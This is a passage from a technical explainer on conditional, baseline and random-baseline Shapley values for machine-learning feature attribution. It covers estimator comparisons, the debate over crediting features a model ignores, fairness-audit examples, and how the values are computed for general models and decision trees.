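3. The number with the smallest total squared error is the average of the group's predictions, which is also the exact-matching estimate of v(S).

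If a group contains only one row, the best estimate is that row's own prediction. In the four-row table from the previous section, only the explicand has c = 1, and its prediction is 42. A surrogate that receives c = 1 can therefore reach zero training error by returning 42. It can do the same for a = 4 and b = 2, so all three features again get 4.75.

The proposition assumes a surrogate flexible enough to give every group its own value, which a straight line is not. Suppose we fit a line that predicts f from x₃ alone, using Yeh and colleagues' outlier and 1,000 ordinary rows. At x₃ = 10, exact matching returns 60, but the line predicts about 5 on average because it must also fit the ordinary rows. With 100,000 ordinary rows, the average prediction is about 0.06. Regularisation has a similar effect in flexible models, because it penalises functions that bend sharply to fit a single row. If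 the penalty is too strong, the surrogate misses real dependence between the features.

Yeh and colleagues accept that strong regularisation can prevent the return to exact matching. But they object that a surrogate depends only on the model's outputs at the training rows, while the true conditional expectation also depends on the model's outputs elsewhere. Any average computed from a sample of the model's outputs has the same limitation. It is a serious problem only if the model changes a lot between the rows, and more rows reduce it.

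The experiment used versions of the outlier example with between 10 and 100,000 rows. Even with 100,000 rows, the surrogate, a nearest-neighbour regression, gave x₃ more credit than x₁ and x₂ received on average. An estimator that sampled from a smoothed version of the data brought x₃'s credit close to zero with more than 10,000 rows. The experiment confirms that a surrogate can fail in this way, but nearest-neighbour regression is an unfavourable choice because its prediction for an outlier depends on the few closest rows, however many others there are.

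Larger networks can memorise their training data too. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural-network surrogate on US census data, and its squared error was 0.0136 on the training rows but 0.0278 on new ones. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate has learned the conditional expectation. Frye and colleagues chose their networks' size and settings by the error on rows kept out of training.

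### How accurate are the estimators?

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared all of these approaches except path-dependent TreeSHAP. Its simulations used eight normally distributed features, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features. Each experiment had 1,000 training rows and 250 explicands, and the models ranged from linear models to those with curved effects and interactions.

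The ranking of the methods depended mainly on how strongly the features were correlated. Assuming independence was accurate at zero correlation but often the worst method at 0.9. Methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution usually did best, as expected with Gaussian data. When Olsen and colleagues switched to skewed data from a Burr distribution, the Gaussian method became less accurate and a method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate. Among methods without such an assumption, generative models were usually best at low and moderate correlations, and separate regression, which trains a new regression for every set S, was best at high correlations.

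Sample size changed the ranking less. With only 100 training rows, the independence assumption performed better relative to the other methods, because they had too little data to learn the dependence between features. With 5,000 or 20,000 rows, its relative performance worsened. Errors tended to shrink as the training set grew, but Olsen and colleagues warn against comparing errors directly across sample sizes, because the model being explained also changed with the size of the training set.

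Real datasets have no known Shapley values to compare with, so Olsen and colleagues measured the squared difference between f(x) and the estimate of v(S), averaged over sets and over rows kept out of training. This score equals the squared error in v(S) plus an unknown constant that is the same for every method, so it can be used to rank estimators but not to tell how close the best one is to the truth. In the simulations, it gave rankings very similar to those based on the true Shapley values.

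*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* adds TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, to this comparison. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training, so a separate regression for every set takes much less computation. The scores below are for selected methods. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

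| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Adult, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (RBShap) | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Kernel weights | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Generative (an autoencoder) | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
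| Neural-network surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN, version 2 | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

The gain over independence is greatest on Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements with an average correlation of 0.89. The diabetes data cover the same 442 patients as Sundararajan and Najmi's study. On these data, kernel weights score 0.143, while a plain linear regression for each set of features does better, at 0.126, and takes two seconds. With so few patients, using all of them to estimate a simple relationship works better than averaging the nearest ones. But a simple assumption can also make the estimates worse than assuming independence, as the Burr method does on the wine data with a score of 0.202.

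TabPFN has the best scores on Abalone and diabetes, where the models being explained are smooth. The 2026 paper's abstract describes it as only marginally worse than the best method elsewhere, which is fair for Adult, a census dataset, but not for wine. On wine, its versions score between 0.129 and 0.145, about twice the random forests' 0.071, and the worst version does no better than assuming independence. The wine model is itself a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended regressions of the same form as the model being explained.

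TabPFN also did badly as a single surrogate for all sets when it had to treat whole columns as missing without being given examples of this. One version scored 5.07 on Abalone this way, compared with 1.14 using separate regressions.

Results for neural-network surrogates also vary between studies. Frye and colleagues' surrogate reduced the error on census data from 0.0344 under independence to 0.0250. Olsen and colleagues tried the same approach on data from the same census and got a score of 0.085, twice as bad as under independence. The two studies explained different models and weighted the sets differently, but the contrast suggests that a surrogate's quality depends heavily on its training.

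All these scores are averages over typical rows, but sparsity is worst for unusual rows. An estimator can have an excellent average score and still be far off for an explicand with x₃ = 10 when nearly all other values of x₃ lie between −3 and 3. The Gaussian method assumes that the straight-line relationship within that range continues to 10, which the data cannot confirm.

### What remains under the exact conditional expectation

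Suppose the model is f = x₁, which ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Knowing x₂ changes the expected prediction from 0 to ρx₂. So x₂ gets ρx₂ if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, and its exact conditional Shapley value is the average, ρx₂/2.

With ρ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1, the unused feature gets 0.45. A Gaussian estimate from 1,000 rows would typically be within about 0.02 of that, and more data would bring it closer to 0.45, not to zero. Chen and colleagues describe this as a property of the conditional approach, which spreads credit among correlated features even if the model doesn't use all of them. The same holds for the 11.25 that x gets in Sundararajan and Najmi's example with the rare record (5,5). The failures of symmetry and demand monotonicity in the first section also came from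 known distributions, so better estimates wouldn't remove them either.

If ρ is zero, the exact credit for x₂ is zero, so any credit an estimator gives it is an error. The equal split among independent features is an error of this kind, and so is the loss of credit when someone adds a column of random numbers. More rows reduce these errors if the estimator can use near matches or relationships across the whole table, but they do not correct a Gaussian method that assumes the wrong kind of dependence.

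Olsen and colleagues report that the ten features in the diabetes data have an average absolute correlation of 0.35, with a maximum of 0.90. Because of these correlations, features the model doesn't use would probably still get some credit even if the study had included every diabetes patient in the world.

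## Should a feature the model ignores ever receive credit?

Some researchers hold that a feature that never changes the model's output must get zero credit. Others think it may deserve credit if it carries information about a feature the model does use. Shapley's theorem doesn't decide between these views, because its axioms apply to the set function v, which in conditional Shapley depends on the data as well as the model.

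### Axioms that hold for v but fail for the model

The model f = y² ignores x, yet for the rare record (5,5) conditional Shapley gives x a credit of 11.25, half of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Shapley's dummy axiom doesn't rule out this credit because it applies to v, the expected prediction given the known features, rather than to f. In this data x = 5 implies y = 5, so knowing x changes the expected prediction even though f doesn't use x.

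Demand monotonicity fails for the same reason in Sundararajan and Najmi's example, where f = 100x + y and the records (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely.

| Explicand | v(∅) | v({x}) | v({y}) | v({x,y}) | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 67.33 | 100.5 | 100 | 100 | 16.58 | 16.08 |
| (1,1) | 67.33 | 100.5 | 51 | 101 | 41.58 | −7.92 |

If y comes second, it contributes −0.5 for the first explicand and 0.5 for the second, consistent with its coefficient of 1. If it comes first, it contributes 32.67 and −16.33, nearly all of which comes from information about x. RBShap gives y −0.67 and 0.33, so its credit rises by exactly 1 when y rises by 1.

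The symmetry example has a different cause. Let f = x + y, where x and y are independent, x is 2 with probability p and otherwise 1, and y is 2 with probability q and otherwise 1. For the explicand (2,2), conditional Shapley gives 1 − p to x and 1 − q to y. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, x gets 0.1 and y gets 0.9, although swapping them leaves f unchanged. RBShap gives the same attributions because the features are independent.

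*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the unequal credit. The attributions explain why a prediction differs from the average, and a value far from its own average contributes more to that difference. RBShap's definition supports this defense, because RBShap averages BShap over random baselines, and x gets a credit of 1 when its baseline value is 1 and 0 when its baseline value is 2. Each of these BShap explanations satisfies symmetry, which requires equal credit only if the two features' baseline values are also equal.

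In both methods, comparison with an average can also have the odd effect of reducing a feature's credit when the model responds to it more strongly. Suppose x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of y, and the explicand has x = 2. Changing the model from √x + y to x + y makes it respond more strongly to x at every point, but Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that the credit for x drops from about 0.032 to 0. This happens because 2 is exactly the average of the three values, while √2 is slightly above the average of their square roots.

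### The claimed failure of linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi's example against linearity uses the records (5,5), (1,1) and (1,2) and compares one-player games with a two-player game. Explaining y² with y alone credits y with 22.5, and explaining x with x alone gives y no credit, but explaining y² + x with both features credits y with 13.25.

With both features in every game, the attributions add up:

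| Model | Prediction minus average | Credit for x | Credit for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 22.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 26.5 | 13.25 | 13.25 |

So conditional Shapley satisfies linearity as long as the feature list stays the same.

This matters for tree ensembles, which sum or average the predictions of many trees. Suppose an ensemble adds one tree that computes y² and another that computes x. Explaining each tree using only its own features and adding the results gives the RBShap attributions, 22.5 for y and 4 for x. To get the conditional attributions, an analyst must include every feature in the ensemble when explaining each tree, and give the features that tree doesn't use whatever credit follows from the data.

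Path-dependent TreeSHAP can't credit a feature the model ignores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that trees hold no information about the distribution of variables they don't use. TreeSHAP's attributions add up across trees, but partly because each tree gives zero to any feature it never splits on.

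### The case for zero credit

Sundararajan and Najmi consider it natural for a feature the model doesn't reference to receive no credit. Janzing and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a causal argument that starts by distinguishing an applicant's real income from the number someone enters into the model.

1. The numbers entered are the causes of the output. This is true whatever the causal relations between income, debt and credit history in the applicant's life.
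2. To measure what one input does, we set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes this as do(X_S = x_S).
3. Setting the inputs in S by hand breaks their statistical link to the rest, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution.

The resulting set function is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S; X')], the same one RBShap uses. If the model ignores an input, setting that input doesn't change the output, so its credit is zero. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP's software was right to use this quantity, even though Lundberg and Lee presented it as an approximation to the conditional expectation. On this view, the conditional expectation is the wrong quantity to estimate, so estimating it more accurately doesn't help.

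The experiments add less than the argument does. They compared RBShap with conditional Shapley on linear models, using simulated data with three and ten features and measurements from smartphone sensors. RBShap came much closer to the correct attribution, defined as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. But that is the formula for RBShap in a linear model, so the definition already favors RBShap. The experiments only measure how far conditional Shapley is from RBShap, and nobody disputes that the two differ.

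The causal argument is sound for someone who wants to know how changing an input would affect the output, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for an explanation wants to know that.

### The case for indirect influence

Aas and colleagues instead ask what prediction we should expect if we know only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. They don't argue specifically for crediting unused features, but that credit follows from using the conditional expectation, because knowing an unused feature can improve the guess.

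Frye and colleagues argue that a model's formula is a poor guide to what the model depends on. If two features, a and b, are equal in every record, the models f = a and f = b make the same prediction for each record. RBShap gives all the credit to a for the first model and to b for the second. Conditional Shapley splits the credit equally for both models, because it measures dependence on the information in a feature, regardless of which column the model uses.

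This example also shows why no method can always satisfy both the dummy and efficiency axioms without running the model on records that cannot occur. Suppose the only records are (0,0) and (1,1), equally likely, and the explicand is (1,1), whose prediction is 0.5 above the average. The models f = a and f = b make the same predictions on both records, so a method that uses only those predictions must give the same attributions for both models. The dummy axiom requires zero for b in the first model and zero for a in the second, so both features would get zero in both models. But efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 0.5.

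Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. They set the inputs in S by hand, as Janzing and colleagues do, but average only over the resulting records that fall in a realistic region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

They designed it to be less sensitive to correlation than conditional Shapley, but it still can't satisfy both axioms. For f = a in the two-record example, setting b to 1 and discarding impossible records leaves only a = 1, so the unused b gets 0.25, as in conditional Shapley.

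### The objection to both methods

Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. They connect the case for credit to work by Adler and others on auditing, which treats a feature as influential if the model's other inputs can stand in for it. The classic example is redlining, in which a lender refuses to lend to people from certain neighbourhoods. Such a rule can exclude people of one race even if it doesn't mention race.

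However, they also find that this kind of credit depends on which features an analyst chooses to list. Suppose a model returns 1 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise, where A and B are independent coin flips. For the explicand (1,1), the gap is 0.75 and each feature gets 0.375. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. Write Δ(B,S) for the change in v when B joins S, so that Δ(B,∅) = 0.25 and Δ(B,A) = 0.5. By the general formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, the credit for B changes from

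½Δ(B,∅) + ½Δ(B,A) = 0.375

to

⅓Δ(B,∅) + ⅙Δ(B,A) = 0.167.

C also gets 0.167, and the credit for A rises to 0.417. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is an innocuous column that matches it, audits of the same model with and without C will report very different credit for B. RBShap would still give A and B 0.375 each and C nothing, provided the model doesn't use C.

If the auditor knows that B causes C, a variant called asymmetric Shapley values can help with duplicates by counting only the orders in which B comes before C. Kumar and colleagues write that a redundant feature then gets zero and leaves the others' credit unchanged. In this example C gets zero, but if the remaining orders have equal weight, B gets 0.333 and A still gets 0.417, so the copy still affects the credit of both A and B.

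RBShap avoids this problem but relies on predictions for unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the methods a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Their objections, which differ for each method, rule out using either one for every purpose, but each could still be right for some purposes.

### Loans and genes

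In 2020, Chen and colleagues gave that reply to Kumar and colleagues. They proposed using RBShap when the explanation should be "true to the model" and conditional Shapley when it should be "true to the data", and ran an experiment for each.

The first used the LendingClub data to train a logistic regression to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. It then replaced up to ten features with their means, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with RBShap's ranking than with the conditional one.

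This result was close to guaranteed because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. RBShap's attribution to feature i is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean. Setting the feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that amount, so the ranking puts the largest reductions first.

Conditional Shapley can give the most credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model's log odds equal an applicant's debt, and the model ignores the number of open accounts. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For an applicant whose standardized values are 1 for debt and 1.5 for open accounts, conditional Shapley gives 0.325 to debt and 0.675 to open accounts. Open accounts rank first, even though closing some would not change the model's output.

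In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to find genes that affect a drug's action. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression to the simulated responses and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. A random ranking would have about four of the 40 genes in its first 100 places. Both methods did better than random, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than RBShap's.

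Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and give the others a coefficient of zero. If it picks the wrong one, RBShap gives the true gene no credit, while conditional Shapley gives it some. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, RBShap did about as well as conditional Shapley had done with Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The experiment is therefore good evidence for spreading credit among correlated genes, though only weak evidence for using conditional Shapley to do it.

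### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The rule "true to the model or true to the data" is useful, but neither half quite fits Chen and colleagues' own example of a loan applicant. When an applicant changes one feature, others may change too. Paying off a debt may also change the number of open accounts, and a higher income may lead to lower debt. The applicant needs to know how real actions would affect the prediction, including through changes to other features.

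You also can't tell from an RBShap credit which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues use the example f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, the average score is 0, and x gets a credit of 2. The maximum score is 2, so raising x further would lower the score, even though the positive credit suggests it would help.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies the do-operation to the real features instead of the numbers entered into the model. It divides each feature's contribution into a direct effect, measured with the other features' distribution held fixed, and an indirect effect, which comes from the change in that distribution. RBShap can only represent direct effects. The conditional approach conditions on a feature instead of intervening on it, so any correlation can produce an indirect part.

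The model f = x₁, which ignores x₂, illustrates the difference. Both features are standard normal, their correlation is 0.9, and the explicand is (1,1). We assume a linear relationship in each case.

| Why x₁ and x₂ are correlated | Average prediction after setting x₂ to 1 | Causal credit for x₂ | Conditional credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
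| A third factor causes both | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

A feature the model ignores can therefore deserve causal credit, but only if changing it would change something the model uses. Conditional Shapley gives it the same credit in all three cases because the joint distribution is the same.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that this makes the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. He notes that its attributions for two features are the average of two opposite causal accounts. If we add causes first, x₂ gets 0.9 when it causes x₁ and 0 when x₁ causes it. The conditional approach gives x₂ the average, 0.45, although the two accounts cannot both be true.

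The arithmetic is right, and it follows directly from the Shapley formula, which averages over the two possible orders. The conclusion depends on reading the credit as a causal effect. Using 0.45 only to measure how informative x₂ is about the prediction doesn't imply that x₂ causes it. Rozenfeld's objection is strong against anyone who uses conditional Shapley to decide what to change, such as a biologist choosing which gene to target, but it doesn't affect someone who wants to know which features would help guess the model's output.

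In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues still recommended RBShap and conditional Shapley over causal methods, which they considered less practical. Causal methods require a graph showing which features affect which others, and few analysts have a reliable one.

*RelShap* (2026) splits the "data" option into two treatments that give different attributions. It considers features linked by a fixed rule, as when a postcode determines a region. If each of two features determines the other, they share the credit equally. If only the first determines the second, some of the second feature's credit moves to the first.

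Users may also need an explanation they can follow. In the 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version of Shapley values that draws each absent feature independently of the others. That version is on the "model" side of Chen and colleagues' rule. However, no version in the study made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, so clarity is a limited argument for zero credit.

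### What a fairness audit would report

Suppose a bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for applicants who work part-time and 0.10 for everyone else, without using the applicant's sex. Half the applicants are women, and 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men work part-time. An auditor examines the prediction for a woman who works part-time. Her predicted risk of 0.30 is 0.10 above the average of 0.20.

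| Method | Credit for sex | Credit for part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| RBShap | 0 | 0.10 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.03 | 0.07 |

RBShap's zero for sex means that the model would give a man with the same working hours the same score. This is the relevant fact if the law forbids the bank to use sex as an input. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who saw the 0.03 might wrongly conclude that the model itself was sensitive to sex.

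But RBShap's zero doesn't show how the model's scores differ between groups. The average predicted risk is 0.26 for women and 0.14 for men. Conditional Shapley reflects this difference. Learning that the applicant is a woman raises her expected risk by 0.06 if sex comes first in the order and by nothing if it comes second, so sex gets a credit of 0.03, half of 0.06. That credit shows that the groups differ but understates the gap of 0.12. The auditor could find the gap more easily by comparing the two groups' average risks.

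Chen and colleagues found similar indirect credit in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, RBShap gave it no credit, while conditional Shapley gave it some and reduced the credit for the others. They suggest using conditional Shapley to detect bias from features that a model excludes, but acknowledge that checking correlations can also reveal which inputs stand in for those features.

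A bank could also exploit the fact that RBShap gives zero credit to a feature the model ignores. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the overall credit RBShap gave to sex fell to zero. Conditional Shapley gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who relied on RBShap might approve the altered network even though its decisions had hardly changed.

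Which finding matters depends on the definition of fairness. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes several common definitions as different ways for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, and the part-time model fails this test. Counterfactual fairness requires predictions to stay the same when we intervene on the attribute. The part-time model fails this test too if sex affects who works part-time, and deciding whether it does requires causal assumptions about society. The distinction between model and data is too coarse to separate these two definitions, because both concern more than the model's formula.

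Raskutti and colleagues also warn that a Shapley value of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose the bank lowers every woman's predicted risk by about 0.086. For a woman who works part-time, learning her sex before her part-time status now raises the expected prediction by 0.017, and learning it afterwards lowers the prediction by the same amount. These changes average to zero, so conditional Shapley gives sex no credit, although the model uses sex directly and women's average predicted risk is still higher than men's, at 0.174 against 0.14.

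Some auditors run both methods. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them in a test for unequal treatment on four prediction tasks from US census data. Running both requires access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone, and describes explanations that are true to the data as the only kind available without that access. An outside auditor with only the bank's records could measure the gap between women and men, but could not tell whether the model used sex or working hours if the two matched in every record.

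## How does Baseline Shapley work?

Baseline Shapley (BShap) defines v(S) as the model's output on an input that takes the features in S from the explicand x and the rest from the baseline x'.

### From hybrid inputs to attributions

Suppose the model is f = ab + c, and the data also include a feature d that the model ignores. The model predicts 7 for the explicand (2,3,1,9) and 0 for the baseline (0,0,0,0). The calculation has four steps.

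1. List the sets of features. Four features have 16.
2. Build the hybrid input for each set. For {a,c} it is (2,0,1,0).
3. Run the model on each hybrid input. Here f(2,0,1,0) = 1, so v({a,c}) = 1.
4. For each feature, find how much v changes when that feature joins each set that lacks it, and average the changes with the Shapley weights.

The table lists the eight sets without d. Adding d to any of them changes the last entry of the hybrid input from 0 to 9 but doesn't change the output.

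| Features from the explicand | Hybrid input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0,0) | 0 |
| a | (2,0,0,0) | 0 |
| b | (0,3,0,0) | 0 |
| c | (0,0,1,0) | 1 |
| a and b | (2,3,0,0) | 6 |
| a and c | (2,0,1,0) | 1 |
| b and c | (0,3,1,0) | 1 |
| a, b and c | (2,3,1,0) | 7 |

Adding feature a raises the output by 6 if b is already present and by 0 otherwise. Since b comes before a in half of all orders, a gets 3, and b gets 3 for the same reason. Feature c always adds 1. The attributions are (3, 3, 1, 0), which add up to 7.

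Features a and b get equal credit, although their values are 2 and 3, because with this baseline the product is zero until both have changed. If a were 4 instead of 2, the product would be 12 and each would get 6.

### Two ways to get zero

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is

f(x_{S∪{i}}; x') − f(x_S; x')

The two hybrid inputs in this expression differ at most in feature i, which has the explicand's value in the first and the baseline's value in the second. If the model doesn't use feature i, as is the case with d, the outputs are equal for every S, so the attribution is zero.

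The attribution is also zero if the explicand and the baseline have the same value for i, because the two hybrid inputs are then identical. If we change the baseline to (2,0,0,0), whose prediction is still 0, feature a gets 0, b gets 6 and c gets 1, although the model still multiplies a by b. A reader who sees a zero has to check the baseline before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi use this property to keep age, which the refused applicant can't change, out of the explanation by giving the baseline the applicant's own age.

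The BShap formula uses only the model, the explicand and the baseline, so a shortage of matching rows cannot affect it. In the four-row example with f = 10a + b and the explicand (4,2,1), changing one value that the model ignores in another row raised the empirical conditional credit for a from 4.75 to 7.33. BShap with a baseline of zeros gives (40, 2, 0) before and after the change. A row number added as an extra column would get zero credit and leave the other features' credit unchanged.

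Data can still affect the attributions indirectly, through the model's training and through the baseline, which an analyst may compute from a dataset, for example by taking each feature's mean. The training data may also contain few rows that resemble the hybrid inputs. The model's outputs for those inputs may then be unreliable, but this adds no sampling error to the attributions.

### BShap as a limit of conditional Shapley

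BShap doesn't use a distribution, but Sundararajan and Najmi construct one under which conditional Shapley gives almost the same attributions. In this distribution, each feature independently takes the explicand's value with a small probability ε and the baseline's value otherwise.

1. Condition on the features in S having the explicand's values. Because the features are independent, this gives no information about the others.
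2. The other n − |S| features all have their baseline values with probability (1 − ε)^(n−|S|), or more if some values are the same in both inputs. This approaches 1 as ε shrinks.
3. The conditional expectation therefore approaches f(x_S; x'), which is BShap's v(S). The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of such values, so the attributions converge too.

For f = ab + c, the conditional attributions under this distribution are 3(1 − ε²) each for a and b, 1 − ε for c, and 0 for d. With ε = 0.01, they are 2.9997, 2.9997, 0.99 and 0. We can't set ε to zero, because no record would then have a = 2, and the average prediction given a = 2 would be undefined.

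The proof requires independent features as well as rare explicand values. Suppose instead that every record is either the baseline, with probability 1 − ε, or the explicand, with probability ε. The explicand's values are as rare as before, but they always occur together, so conditional Shapley gives all four features, including d, about 1.75 each.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that BShap and conditional Shapley on the training data differ in their properties only because they use different distributions. This is correct, but the constructed distribution describes no real population, so the result doesn't make BShap an estimate of the conditional Shapley values for a bank's actual applicants.

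### Real rows and shuffled features

Random Baseline Shapley (RBShap) is the same as conditional Shapley when the features are independent. Its set function averages f(x_S; X') over random baselines X', and only the features of X' outside S affect the result. With independent features, averaging over only the baselines that match the explicand on S gives the same value, because this restriction doesn't change the distribution of the other features. For these baselines, the hybrid input is X' itself, so the average is E[f(X') | X'_S = x_S], the set function of conditional Shapley.

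An analyst could make the features independent by shuffling each column of the data separately. Sundararajan and Najmi note that an earlier method by Datta, Sen and Zick used the kind of distribution this produces, and they show that using it can change the answer. In an example with f = ab, the explicand is (1,1), and the data points (0,0) and (1,1) are equally likely. Shuffling the columns makes all four combinations equally likely.

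| Baseline | BShap credit for a | BShap credit for b | Weight with real rows | Weight after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

With real rows, each feature gets 0.25, for a total of 0.5. After shuffling, each gets 0.375, for a total of 0.75. Each total is the explicand's prediction, 1, minus the average prediction, which is 0.5 for the real rows and 0.25 for the shuffled ones.

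Using the average record, (0.5, 0.5), as a single baseline also gives each feature 0.375, because a product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed. Averaging the rows and then explaining therefore gives a different result from explaining with each row as the baseline and then averaging the attributions. For a linear model, the three procedures agree because the attributions depend only on the means of the baseline values.

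### How many times must the model run?

In general, calculating BShap exactly requires running the model once for each of the 2ⁿ sets. RBShap with 100 background rows takes up to 100 times as many runs.

Features that have the same value in the explicand and the baseline don't add to the computation, because switching them doesn't change the input. The exact algorithm in SHAP, the Python library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, works well when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background. With 15 such features and one baseline, there are 32,768 hybrid inputs.

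For more features, software usually estimates the values by sampling. One method draws a random order, starts from the baseline and switches the features to the explicand's values one at a time. This takes n + 1 runs, and the changes in the output always add up to f(x) − f(x'). A simple improvement is to go through the same order in reverse as well. For the model f = ab + c, the order a, b, c, d gives 0 to a, 6 to b, 1 to c and 0 to d. The reverse order gives 6 to a, 0 to b, 1 to c and 0 to d. Averaging these two of the 24 possible orders gives the exact answer, (3, 3, 1, 0).

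Pairing each order with its reverse works because the whole effect of an interaction between two features goes to whichever comes second, and each feature is second in one of the two orders. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that paired sampling is exact if no interaction involves more than two features. Paired sampling is not exact for f = abc with an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros. The order a, b, c and its reverse give an average credit of 0.5 to a, 0.5 to c and 0 to b, but the correct credit is 1/3 each, so an analyst needs more pairs of orders.

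KernelSHAP takes a different route and fits a regression. It looks for numbers β₀, β₁, ..., βₙ such that β₀ plus the sum of βᵢ over the features in S is as close as possible to v(S), giving each set the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n,|S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n,|S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the fit to be exact there. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of sets.

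Chen and colleagues compared these sampling methods on BShap, using models with 100 decision trees, for which they could compute the exact values. A paired version of KernelSHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, adaptive methods, which take more samples for features whose marginal contributions vary a lot, did best. They suspected that this was because many of the 280 features hardly matter. To test this, they added 100 useless features to the 10-feature dataset, and the adaptive methods slowed down least. The comparison used one explicand and one baseline per dataset, so the ranking may not hold everywhere.

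### A shortcut for trees

For decision trees, software can compute BShap exactly without going through all the sets. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) illustrate this in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* with a single leaf that adds 4 to the prediction. A record reaches the leaf if age is below 55, sugar is at least 75 and cholesterol is below 210.

| Feature | Explicand | Baseline | Condition for reaching the leaf |
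|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 60 | must come from the explicand |
| Sugar | 60 | 80 | must come from the baseline |
| Cholesterol | 200 | 180 | either will do |

If age changes first, the leaf's contribution rises from 0 to 4 and then falls to 0 when sugar changes. If sugar changes first, the contribution stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 to age, −2 to sugar and 0 to cholesterol. Neither the explicand nor the baseline reaches this leaf, so it affects the attributions only through hybrid inputs.

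In general, suppose a leaf adds w to the prediction, and a hybrid input reaches it only if p particular features come from the explicand and q others come from the baseline. In a random order, the p features all come before the q features with probability 1/C(p+q, p). When they do, the last of the p features gets w and the first of the q features gets −w. Averaged over all orders, each of the p features therefore gets w/[p × C(p+q, p)], and each of the q gets −w/[q × C(p+q, p)]. By linearity, the software can add these amounts over all leaves and trees.

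TreeSHAP's exact algorithm for RBShap repeats this kind of work for every pair of an explicand and a background row. Nadel and Wettenstein avoid the repetition by recording only which splits each background row passes on the path to a leaf. A path with three splits has eight possible patterns, so five million rows reduce to eight counts. With 3 million explicands, 5 million background rows and 127 features, their program took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

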